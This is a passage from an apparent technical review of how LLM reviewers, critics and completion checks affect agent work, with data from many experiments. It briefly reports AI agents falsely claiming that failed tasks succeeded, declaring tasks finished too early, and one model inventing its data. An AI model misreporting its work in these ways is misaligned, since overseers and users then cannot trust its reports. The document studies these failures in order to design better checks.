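A code reviewer usually points to a particular fault, which the author can often test. In these studies, by contrast, Zhang's models received no objection, Cuadron and Gupta's were given no reason, and Mao and colleagues' were given a claim they could not check.

Specific criticism seems to help overall. On Bui's exam questions, four models without the checklist averaged 26% to 55% on the two success rates (correct answers kept and wrong ones repaired) after criticism alone, and 57% to 72% when the criticism included a concrete hint. But a specific objection can include a harmful fix. In Farrag's test of proposed edits, applying the reviewer's code directly broke 29% of the correct programs. Authority may also matter, since an orchestrator usually passes on an objection as an instruction to revise.

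These differences can change whether the orchestrator should ask for a revision. Without a checklist, the boundary r/(r + d) is about 0.95 for the false alarms within a single conversation, 0.81 for Bui's unfinished code and 0.64 for the finished reports. In the running example, a rejected piece from an author who is right 95% of the time has a 78% chance of being correct. That is below the boundary for the unfinished code but above the one for the reports. Leaving aside the resources a round takes, the orchestrator should therefore ask for a revision if the author behaves like the coding agents, but not if it behaves like the report writers.

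Tanveer's pilot did use a model reviewer's own false objections, but only 18 of them. A designer can run the same test on their own system by collecting correct work that the reviewer has rejected, sending the author the actual objections and checking whether the work that comes back is still correct. The sample sizes given for fa also apply to d, so supporting a 5% limit on d requires 59 separate tasks with no damage. The test should use the same prompts and conversation history as the real loop, since both can change how readily the author accepts a false objection.

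## Experiments on full review-and-revise loops

Whether a loop is worth running depends not only on the author's repair and damage rates but also on the reviewer and the acceptance rule, which determine which work the author revises. Several experiments have run the author, reviewer and acceptance rule together and compared the result with the same author working alone.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

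Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic to predict, during an agent's run, whether the run would fail. Given a step from a failing run and a step from a successful one, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time (area under the ROC curve of 0.94). When the predicted risk exceeded 60%, the orchestrator either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. The orchestrator could intervene up to three times per run.

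The experiment covered three agents and three benchmarks: HotpotQA, GAIA (assistant tasks that need web browsing and other tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). Each intervention used either raw or calibrated scores, and the ranges below cover the four resulting variants:

| Agent | HotpotQA, alone | HotpotQA, with critic | GAIA, alone | GAIA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
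|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% | 19% | 9–15% | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% | 34% | 23–31% | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–38% | 47% | 12–17% | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even the best variant cost MiniMax about 26 points on HotpotQA. The only statistically significant gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld.

Changing the critic's threshold for intervening did not help. Vasudev and colleagues tried six values between 0.4 and 0.9 for Qwen on HotpotQA, and its success rate was between 43% and 54%, compared with 57% without the critic. Intervening at random steps, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all, rather than from choosing the wrong moment.

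Every loss began with an intervention in the first two steps of a run, when the agent already had the right answer. In one run, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, but the first intervention led it to search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the critic on, MiniMax gave no answer in 46% of its HotpotQA runs, compared with 3% without it.

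### What a 50-task pilot can tell

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it. In the formula below, r is the share of failing runs that the critic turns into successes, and d is the share of successful runs that it turns into failures. Both shares include runs in which the critic didn't intervene. The critic helps if the agent's failure rate is above d/(r + d), which is the revision boundary expressed as a failure rate.

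In a pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, 89% of runs failed. With r at 12% and d at 56%, the break-even failure rate was 82%. The rule therefore predicted a small gain, and the full test on 202 tasks showed one.

The evidence from the pilot is thin, though. Its percentages match 16 rescued and 9 spoiled runs out of 150, with three runs for each of 50 tasks. If the critic had no effect on average, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The estimated gain from undoing actions was also 4.7 points in the pilot but only 1 to 2 on the full set. Fifty tasks are enough to detect a loss as large as MiniMax's, or about 13 tasks, but not to distinguish a gain of two or three points from no gain.

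Predicting failures more accurately would not have helped much. Even if the orchestrator had intervened only in HotpotQA runs that would otherwise fail, success would have risen by just 4 to 8 points. Qwen failed on 43% of the questions, and the intervention corrected only about 18% of those failures.

Choosing the better of two untouched runs would have gained 7 to 11 points. For Qwen, the first run failed and the second succeeded on about 11% of questions, without any critic. Some of the rescues and losses attributed to the critic are therefore probably ordinary variation between runs. Getting the full gain from two runs would also require always choosing the better one, and the critic's scores identified the right run in 9 of the 19 cases where the two disagreed.

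Both interventions were crude, and the warning did not identify a fault. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the warning, Qwen's success on HotpotQA rose from 50% to 54%, still below its score when working alone, and MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%. A gentler intervention can do better if the orchestrator uses it selectively. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), a learned rule refreshed an agent's view of its environment only when it predicted a benefit. Over 300 runs, success rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 failures turned into successes and 2 successes turned into failures. The rule never intervened when the agent's information was up to date.

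### Fixed rounds, majority votes and a learned rule

Wu and colleagues tested their stopping rule, VRR-Stop, on loops in which the author rewrites its whole answer. In the main stress test, Qwen2.5-3B was both author and reviewer on 500 grade-school word problems. The reviewer cast eight votes on each version, and the author could revise up to five times. To make revision harmful, the experimenters altered a number or condition in the copy of the problem that the author saw when revising. VRR-Stop used up to 300 labelled examples to estimate r and d, and inferred the reviewer's error rates from the pattern of votes.

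| Acceptance rule | Correct at the end | Average revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first version | 70.0% | 0 |
| Accept when most votes are favourable | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Accept when at least seven of eight votes are favourable | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| VRR-Stop with the true error rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |
| Revise five times, then accept | 11.6% | 5 |

Requiring seven favourable votes instead of five made the final work worse. A stricter threshold sends more correct work back for revision, and in this test, revising correct work spoiled it 79% of the time.

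VRR-Stop beat the majority vote by 3.2 points, a statistically clear difference. Its advantage over never revising was 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so the test does not show that running the loop was worthwhile. VRR-Stop also did worse when given the true error rates, which suggests that some of its estimation errors happened to help.

Forced revision still lowered accuracy when the reviewer was better. With a specialised mathematics reviewer whose J was 0.81, five revisions cut the share of correct answers from 73% to 10%. VRR-Stop with the true error rates ended at 66%, also below the 73% scored without revision.

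The results were very different when the author saw the real problem. The first two rows below use the same model as author and reviewer:

| Model and problem text | J | No revision | Five revisions | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered | 0.23 | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
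| Mistral-7B, altered | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

With the original text, the damage rate was 2% and the repair rate was 42%, so revising five times was the best policy. The altered text caused most of the collapse in the other rows. Something similar could happen in practice if an author works from an outdated or shortened copy of the request, but the damage rates in those rows should not be taken as typical.

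The altered tests also favour any rule that rarely revises. VRR-Stop's main achievement is keeping most of the gain in the first row and avoiding the collapse in the next three with a single procedure. A designer who knew which situation applied could have done about as well by always revising or never revising. But when a program could measure quality directly, Hammar and colleagues' learned threshold beat every fixed number of rounds.

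VRR-Stop also assumes that the rates stay the same. In another test, the first drafts were cut short, and two revisions raised the share of correct answers from 45% to 87%. From the third round on, the experimenters altered the problem text, and by the sixth only 12% of answers were correct. VRR-Stop ended at 69% because it relied on rates measured in the first round, before the change.

### When the votes carry almost no information

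The stopping rule VRR-Stop failed when Llama-3-8B was the reviewer. Llama-3-8B accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of defective ones. VRR-Stop estimates how often a reviewer rejects correct answers and accepts defective ones by sorting answers into a group with many favourable votes and a group with few, but here the two groups were almost indistinguishable. It estimated that Llama-3-8B rejected 8% of correct answers, when the true rate was 61%.

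A correct answer received about three favourable votes out of eight, the number the rule assumed for a defective one, so the rule kept triggering harmful revisions. Collecting more votes made the problem worse, as the estimate fell from 27% with 120 answers to 8% with 300. Comparing the acceptance rates for correct and defective work on a small set of labelled answers would have exposed the problem.

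VRR-Guard, the fallback that needs none of these estimates, ran with a margin of five of the eight votes. In the Llama test it kept 79.3% of answers correct, 45 points more than a rule that kept the version with the most votes. Its caution lowered accuracy by 6.5 points compared with five revisions in the favourable setting, and by 2 points compared with no revision for Mistral. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by comparing results on these same settings, so it may do less well on others.

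*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found a similar trade-off between caution and improvement in tests of up to three rounds of correction on two small Qwen3 models. After one round, keeping a new answer only if its score rose did better than always replacing the old one. Further rounds added nothing under that rule, but brought some further gains when the new answer always replaced the old one.

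### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

An orchestrator can also ignore the reviewer's verdict and stop the loop when the drafts change little. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between successive drafts. The loop stopped after two small changes in a row, or after six rounds. Llama 3.1 8B served as writer, critic and judge of quality on 60 HotpotQA questions.

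| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6 | — | 0.670 |
| Wait for the critic's approval | 6 | no change | 0.670 |
| Stop when drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Always three rounds | 3 | −53% | 0.671 |
| Return the first draft | 1 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Also stop when the judge's score stops rising | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |

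The distance rule saved tokens without a detectable loss of quality, but a cap of three rounds saved more and a cap of one saved the most. The critic never approved a draft early enough to save a round. Consulting the judge in every round used more tokens than the shorter loop saved.

Choosing each question's highest-scoring draft would have raised quality to 0.785, but none of the practical rules could find that draft. Part of the gap between 0.785 and the quality those rules reached is probably due to noise, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate quality. The questions had short answers that the writer could often get right on the first attempt, so extra rounds might help more on tasks with longer output.

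Distance between drafts cannot show whether an answer is correct, because drafts stop changing both when the author has finished and when it keeps repeating the same mistake. *Seq@K* (2026) found that some models resubmitted failed code unchanged even after feedback, and that DeepSeek and Qwen models were more prone to this than the others. An important correction can also produce little distance. Repairing the digit counter from the first example means changing a 12 to a 0, which might barely affect an embedding.

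### Tests on stronger models

Most of these authors and reviewers were small or old. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 116 recent programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the draft and returned a final program, either the original or a new version, without running any code. The published counts of fixes and breakages give these rates:

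| Author | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 79% | 6% |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 64% | 7% |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 30% | 3% |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 30% | 12% |

Codex's revisions improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse. Only ten of Claude's drafts had errors to fix, while 106 were already correct, and Codex sometimes replaced a working method with a new one that failed. Given how often Codex fixed Claude's incorrect drafts and broke its correct ones, revision would stop helping once more than 71% of drafts were correct, although the fix rate is based on only ten drafts. Using Claude alone was also cheaper than having it review Codex's drafts, at $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44, and was correct slightly more often.

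Review changed little on larger software tasks. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 33 of 44 selected tasks without review and 32 with an ordinary review. Damage from revision can be rare when test results determine when to stop. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gave a coding agent up to four rounds on each of 55 software issues and ended the loop once the tests passed. At most 2.9% of rounds made the code worse.

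*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote complete data-science projects and graded projects by all seven. The model that wrote a project revised it twice, each time after receiving a score and comment on each of 26 criteria and a report of whether the code ran. The average score from the grader that gave this feedback rose from 59% to 76%, and most of the gain came after the first revision.

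Alexander also let the authors revise without feedback, and gave them the whole budget in one session. The scores below come from models other than the author:

| Author | One long session | Two revisions, no feedback | Two revisions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 78% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 8% | 45% |

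For the two strongest authors, feedback helped barely more than extra time did. Haiku gained a great deal from feedback because it often invented its data, which earned a score of zero under the rules, and the graders told it when it had done this. A loop that appears to improve work should therefore be compared with the same author working on the same budget without a reviewer.

Revision also broke 26 of the 214 submissions that had been running correctly, or 12%. The cause was usually an exhausted budget. Revision broke the project in 2 of the 115 cases where the author ended its own session, and in 24 of the 99 where it ran out of time or tool calls or stopped without formally finishing. An orchestrator could have avoided these breakages by keeping the last version that ran.

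In one case, Haiku scored a project by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 99% and commented only on the discussion section. Gemini corrupted two formatting commands in its rewrite and used up its remaining tool calls trying to repair them, and the score fell to 89%. Accepting the project at 99% would have avoided the damage, but a fixed threshold would have been hard to choose because the graders' average scores on the same submissions ranged from 55% to 78%. About half of the score changes in the final round were no larger than the differences when a grader marked the same project again, so a rule that stops when the score stops rising would often respond to noise.

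Alexander left out the developers' most capable models because of their cost. Every run had three rounds, so the experiment did not test a stopping rule. The scores measure how well a project met the criteria rather than whether its analysis was right. When Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project, only the simulated-data fault substantially changed the score.

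## Experiments on the verdict that work is finished

A later review can catch a mistake made in the middle of a loop, but no review follows the final verdict. A false acceptance at that point delivers the defect to the user, and a false rejection wastes correct work. Agents also report that they have finished, and this claim is a separate signal from the reviewer's verdict, each with its own error rates.

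### A final check on customer-service work

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, added a final check to agents working on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. Six models handled 16 retail tasks, such as returns, exchanges and changes to orders. When an agent ended the conversation, the same model read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and ruled on whether the job was complete. It had no access to the shop's database. The 229 runs came out as follows:

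| | Check passes | Check rejects | Agent never claimed to finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is correct | 76 | 16 | 0 | 92 |
| Result is invalid | 48 | 83 | 6 | 137 |

With the check, 21% of runs ended in a false acceptance, compared with the 57% that would have without it. Runs with the check cost 0.8 cents more on average, but most of that difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the check used less than 1% of the tokens.

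Of the results that reached the check, 41% were correct. Among those it accepted, 61% were correct, so nearly two in five were still wrong. Among those it rejected, 16% were correct.

The check also worked much better on weak agents than on strong ones. The published rates for each model imply that it caught 54 of 69 invalid results from GLM-4 Flash and Qwen Turbo, which were right about 10% of the time, but only 8 of 32 from the two DeepSeek models, which were right more than 60% of the time. Each model reviewed its own work, so the difference could come from the defects or from the reviewers. In a small pilot on airline tasks, the check rejected 25 of 41 invalid results, about the same share as in retail, but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones.

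### What the check is worth

Zhang and colleagues value an addition to an agent by comparing it with the same agent working alone:

value = V × (rise in success rate) + L × (fall in false acceptances) − (extra cost)

V is the value of a correct result, and L is the defect loss, as before. With the check, success on tasks that change an order or an account was 6.6 percentage points higher, false acceptances were 48.4 points lower, and the cost was $0.0079 higher. Averaged over V of $1, $5 and $20, the check was worth $1.53 per run when L was $2 and $97.31 when L was $200.

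Setting the value to zero gives the break-even defect loss:

L = [(extra cost) − V × (rise in success rate)] / (fall in false acceptances)

With V at $5, this is −$0.66, which would make the check worthwhile even if false acceptances did no harm. That cannot be right, because the check runs after the work is over and so cannot raise the success rate. The 6.6 points must come from differences between the two sets of runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recalculate without the success term, which gives $0.96 and $96.75. The break-even loss is then 1.6 cents.

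In their comparison, whether the check or a prewritten plan for each task is worth more depends on L, the cost of a false acceptance. The plan raised the success rate by 19 points and cut false acceptances by 17. With the check's success term removed, the plan is worth more than the check only if L is less than about $5.

### Counting the correct work withheld

This formula counts every correct result as a success, even if the user never receives it, so the 16 correct results that the check blocked still count as successes. Zhang and colleagues list the harm from withholding them among the items that a real deployment would have to add.

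The retail counts are enough to add it. The check prevented a false acceptance in 83 of 229 runs and withheld a correct result in 16, so its value per run is

0.362L − 0.070W − $0.008

The break-even defect loss becomes about 0.19W plus 2 cents. If a withheld result costs $20, L has to be at least $3.88. The next table gives the value per run in dollars, compared with accepting everything the agents called finished:

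| L | W | Check, ignoring withheld work | Check, counting withheld work | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| $2 | $5 | 0.72 | 0.37 | −0.86 |
| $2 | $20 | 0.72 | −0.68 | −6.89 |
| $200 | $20 | 72.48 | 71.08 | 106.38 |

When a withheld result costs ten times as much as a false acceptance, the orchestrator should skip the check and accept everything. When L is $200, counting withheld work hardly matters, but the last column shows that refusing everything is better than following the check. This is because the odds that a passed result is correct are only about 1.6 to 1, so by the one-shot cost rule, the orchestrator should not accept even passed work once L is more than 1.6 times W. The $97 gain is relative to using an agent with no check, which nobody should do at those stakes.

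### What a late rejection leaves in place

These calculations assume that rejecting a result avoids the entire loss from a defect. In customer service it often doesn't, because the agent changes the shop's records as it works. If it has refunded the wrong order, rejecting the result stops the orchestrator from reporting success but doesn't reverse the refund. Rejecting correct work is also risky, because an agent that starts the job again could issue the same refund twice.

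If a share s of the harm happens before the review, a correct rejection saves only (1 − s)L. With W at $20 and three quarters of the harm already done, the break-even defect loss rises from $3.88 to about $15.50.

Detecting a fault doesn't ensure that anyone corrects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the faults in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In about a third of them, something detected the fault, but the response never removed the bad state. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that recovered. Most faults entered early, often as a wrong decision or an invented fact about the state of the task, and the run usually contained evidence that could have been used to stop them.

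This is a reason to review an irreversible action before the agent takes it. The reviewer might make as many mistakes at that point, but a false rejection would cause a delay or an extra question to the customer, while a correct rejection would prevent the whole loss.

### Gates that let most premature stops through

Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, studied small models that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. These agents often declare a task done too early, for example before sending an email they have prepared. Lee and Choi compared two gates that an agent must pass before stopping. In the first, the same model acts as a strict reviewer, told to demand direct evidence for every requirement and to reject when unsure. In the second, the agent chooses its next action four more times from the same screen, and it may stop only if every valid choice is also to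 stop.

| Gate | Accepted, task failed | Rejected, task failed | Accepted, task succeeded | Rejected, task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 95 | 17 | 113 | 4 |
| Unanimous repeats | 101 | 36 | 132 | 0 |

The strict reviewer stopped 15% of the attempts to finish on failed tasks and the unanimity rule stopped 26%, so the share they wrongly accepted (fa) was 85% and 74%. A pass from the strict reviewer raised the chance of success only from 51% to 54%, despite its instructions. The labels are rough because they record whether the task eventually succeeded, not whether it was complete when the agent tried to stop. If a gate rightly rejected an early stop and the agent then finished the task, the rejection counted as a mistake.

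Rejection also did little to help the agent. After the strict reviewer rejected its work, the agent tried to stop again 73% of the time, and 76% of the rejected runs failed.

The number of votes the gate required made a large difference for OpenCUA-7B, a model trained for desktop work, on 361 tasks:

| Rule for accepting a stop | Tasks solved | False finishes | Runs that reached the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
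| Agent's first decision | 26.1% | 241 | 19 |
| Majority of repeats | 27.2% | 232 | 29 |
| Unanimous repeats | 30.6% | 172 | 65 |

The majority rule overturned only 6% of attempts to stop, because the model's bias towards stopping showed up in most of the repeats. Requiring unanimity overturned half of them. This prevented about 70 false finishes, but the agent solved only about 16 more tasks, and about 45 more runs reached the step limit. Most of the affected tasks still failed, but were no longer reported as successes. This is worthwhile when L is large compared with the cost of the extra steps.

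### The agent's own claim

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, measured what an agent's claim is worth without any reviewer. Agents wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot and could end each attempt by reporting success or failure. A hidden program then judged the outcome. For the three best systems, the results were:

| Agent and surrounding software | Successes reported as successes | Failures reported as successes | Chance of success after such a claim |
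|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 54 of 55 | 3 of 20 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own | 36 of 37 | 13 of 38 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 30 of 34 | 11 of 41 | 73% |

An orchestrator can treat an agent's claim of success as evidence, just as it would a verdict. Such a claim multiplied the odds of actual success by about 6.5 for Astra and about 3 for Opus. A pass from the retail check multiplied them by only 2.3, though the tasks were very different. Opus often ran out of tool calls or time before making any claim, so an orchestrator should not treat a missing claim as a report of failure.

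The robot agents could look at the result, but on longer jobs an agent may see nothing wrong with unfinished work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 46 long computing tasks, with partial credit and a limit of about 90 minutes. Most of each score came from hidden tests with harder inputs than those the agents could see. Of the 660 unsuccessful runs in the paper's breakdown, 518 ran out of time and 124 ended because the agent chose to stop.

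Li and colleagues classify 14 of those 124 stops as false finishes, in which the agent scored at least 0.75 but below the 0.95 needed to pass. Seven models stopped on the same task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since so many stopped at a similar point, they probably missed the same hidden requirement, and a reviewer that sees only what they saw might miss it too. The other 110 stops came at lower scores. Kimi K2.6 stopped with an average score of 0.11, which looks more like giving up than wrongly judging the work finished.

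### Calling a run hopeless

There is little direct evidence on the opposite error, in which a reviewer declares recoverable work hopeless. Zhang and colleagues did not follow up on the rejected cases, so their data don't show how many of the 83 invalid results another attempt could have saved. The closest evidence comes from judges that watch a run in progress and can end it, whereas the agent carried on after the mid-task interventions described earlier.

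Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, replayed completed runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. At regular intervals, a judge read the last three steps and estimated the chance that the run would fail. Liang and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that it would stop at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration set. They compared the judges with StopLoss, a group of small models trained on the outcomes of past runs:

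| Judge | Author | Would-be successes stopped | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25 of 306 | 24 of 119 | +117% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32 of 306 | 29 of 119 | +39% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 28 of 306 | 17 of 119 | +8% |
| StopLoss | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 | −4.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 326 | 32 of 99 | +35% |

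More than half of the runs that each GPT judge stopped would have succeeded. Opus was a better judge, but using it saved 16% of the cost of the runs, while the monitoring cost 45% of that same total. Early stopping lowers the cost per solved issue only if the share of running costs it saves exceeds the monitoring cost, as a share of the same total, plus the share of successes lost.

Under this measure, losing a success is no worse than the computing cost of replacing it. StopLoss saved about $1.55 of the $28.44 that the full set of Luna runs cost, but it lost three solved issues. Unless the orchestrator retried the stopped issues, stopping them was worthwhile only if a solved issue was worth less than about 50 cents. On a harder set of issues with longer runs, the same threshold stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded.

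Judges are also poor at identifying where a run went wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate points in failed runs to estimate the chance of success from each point. Four leading models had labeled the step where each run failed. For 66% of those labels, the chance of success did not drop at the labeled step, and only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step. An orchestrator that gave up at the first mistake a judge identified would often abandon a run whose chance of success had not dropped.

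The runs that Srinivasan and colleagues replayed suggest why early verdicts are so weak. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors were slightly better than chance at telling hard issues from easy ones, but no better than chance at picking the better of two attempts at the same issue. A low score therefore meant mainly that the issue was hard, and it would be just as hard for a new attempt. A new attempt also had fewer tokens to work with (55,000 when the limit was 75,000), which helps explain why continuing usually beat restarting.

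### What another attempt is worth

A short calculation shows how the budget and the chance of repair interact. Suppose the work is defective, a correct result is worth 20 times the cost of a round, and each repair attempt takes three rounds. The orchestrator recognises a successful repair and stops there. The expected gain from continuing, in units of the round cost, is:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2 rounds left | 3 rounds left | 6 rounds left | 12 rounds left |
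|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | 7 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| 20% | −2 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10% | −2 | −1 | −1.9 | −3.4 |

With two rounds left, the orchestrator should stop however promising the work is, because there is no time to finish a repair. With three or more, whether to continue depends on the chance of repair, and the budget determines how much value a wrong decision loses. Calling the work hopeless loses 13 rounds' worth of value in the top right corner of the table, but only one round's worth when the chance of repair is 20% and a single attempt remains.

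In practice the orchestrator must estimate the chance of repair, and each failure lowers the estimate. Suppose the author cannot repair half of such tasks and has a 50% chance of repairing each of the others on each attempt. The first attempt then has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 15%, so the orchestrator should give up after two failures. If a correct result were worth 100 rounds instead of 20, the break-even chance would be 3% and the orchestrator should allow four attempts. Both limits would be lower if the reviewer passed some defects.

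## Acceptance rules in deployed systems

Builders who publish an acceptance rule rarely publish their reviewer's error rates. But the rule and their stated reason for it often imply how they weigh a shipped defect against a wasted round or a false alarm.

### What happens when the rounds run out

Honegumi RAG Assistant writes Python scripts for Bayesian optimisation, a method of choosing which experiment to run next. A model reviews each script and either approves it or sends it back with feedback. According to *Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.nodes.reviewer*, the assistant approves the script after two revisions regardless of quality, "to prevent infinite loops". It checks the revision count before calling the reviewer, so it approves the third version without review.

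With the running example's author and reviewer (p = 0.80, fr = 0.15, fa = 0.20, r = 0.5, d = 0.2), this rule would treat 100 scripts as follows:

| Version accepted | Scripts | Correct | Defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, after a pass | 72 | 68 | 4 | 6% |
| Second, after a pass | 17 | 15 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Third, without review | 11 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 43% |

The cap lets through only 11 scripts, but they contain 44% of the shipped defects. The odds that one is correct are about 1.3 to 1. If the only alternative is to return nothing, accepting them makes sense only when L is less than about 1.3 times W. L may be that low for a script that a scientist will read before running. Even then, a third review would take little extra work, and most of the bad scripts could at least carry a warning.

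The assistant also approves the script if the call to the reviewer fails. During an outage, its false acceptance rate is therefore 100%.

The payments company Stripe uses a similar cap but returns the branch to the person who requested it when the cap is reached. According to Stripe's *Minions*, the company's unattended coding agents get at most two runs of its automated tests. If the first run fails and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one chance to repair the code. Stripe limits the runs because they use tokens, computing power and time, and because further rounds bring diminishing returns. It merges more than 1,300 of these agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, all reviewed by people, but does not report how many branches reach the cap.

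Stripe loses relatively little by stopping early, because an engineer can often use the unfinished branch as a starting point. When that happens, W is the cost of finishing the job by hand, not the whole value of the change.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a product that lets the customer decide what to do with work that fails review. A separate grader checks the agent's work against the customer's written criteria, for up to three rounds by default and 20 at most. If the work still falls short, the system reports that it reached the limit rather than "satisfied". The customer's program can then discard the work, use it or pass it to a person, depending on the losses each option could cause.

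### Requiring five passes

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) sets a much stricter rule for proofs of International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A model writes a proof, and a verifier lists its errors and gaps for the model to fix. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, because Huang and Yang did not want to miss any issues.

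Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier's error rates. If it had the running example's false rejection rate of 15% and its errors were independent, only 44% of correct proofs would pass five reviews. The rule is sensible if false rejections do little harm, as Huang and Yang argue. An optional step removes false objections from the report before the author sees it. If one gets through, they encourage the author to make the proof clearer, as a researcher might after a mistaken referee report. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also checks the verifier's objections, to reduce invented faults.

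The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad with each of three models. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they instead picked the best of 32 attempts.

In a less encouraging test by Google DeepMind, described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 advanced problems. They kept the five-pass rule, abandoned a run after ten failures in a row and allowed up to 100 runs. The pipeline returned proofs for 28 problems, but human experts gave it only 24.8% of the available points, compared with 17.6% for Gemini alone. At seven points per problem, that is 52 points out of 210, enough for at most seven perfect proofs, so at least 21 of the 28 proofs had faults.

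If the verifier accepted defective proofs 20% of the time and its errors were independent, only about one defective proof in 3,000 would pass five times. The verifier was probably missing the same faults every time, and restarting the pipeline up to 100 times gave it many chances to produce a proof with such a fault.

Another proof system did much better with its verifier. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 18 research problems proposed by mathematicians. The verifier first checks that the proof addresses the exact problem and that its citations support it, then goes through the argument step by step. When GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts confirmed all 17.

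An and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of zero, but it is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong, not fa. If the 17 proofs were independent, we could be 95% confident that at least 84% of accepted proofs are correct. But QED solved only five of the problems, so the 17 proofs probably cover at most five problems. Five independent successes would support a lower limit of only 55%. An and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so fr is unknown.

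On harder problems, QED also sets separate limits for revising the proof, revising the plan and starting again with a new plan. An agent reads the verifier's objections and chooses which of the three to do. This keeps QED from using every round to revise a proof whose plan cannot work, since the repair rate would be close to zero.

The proof agent in *Reasoning Cache* (2026) averages several verification scores for each proof and stops early if the average is perfect, which requires every review to be perfect. If it reaches its round limit first, it returns the highest-scoring proof, so the user can receive a proof that didn't meet the strict rule for stopping early.

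### Reviewers that comment on people's code

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its automated code reviewer in return for higher precision, so the reviewer misses more real bugs but raises fewer false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that people stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, and it then no longer protects them from bugs.

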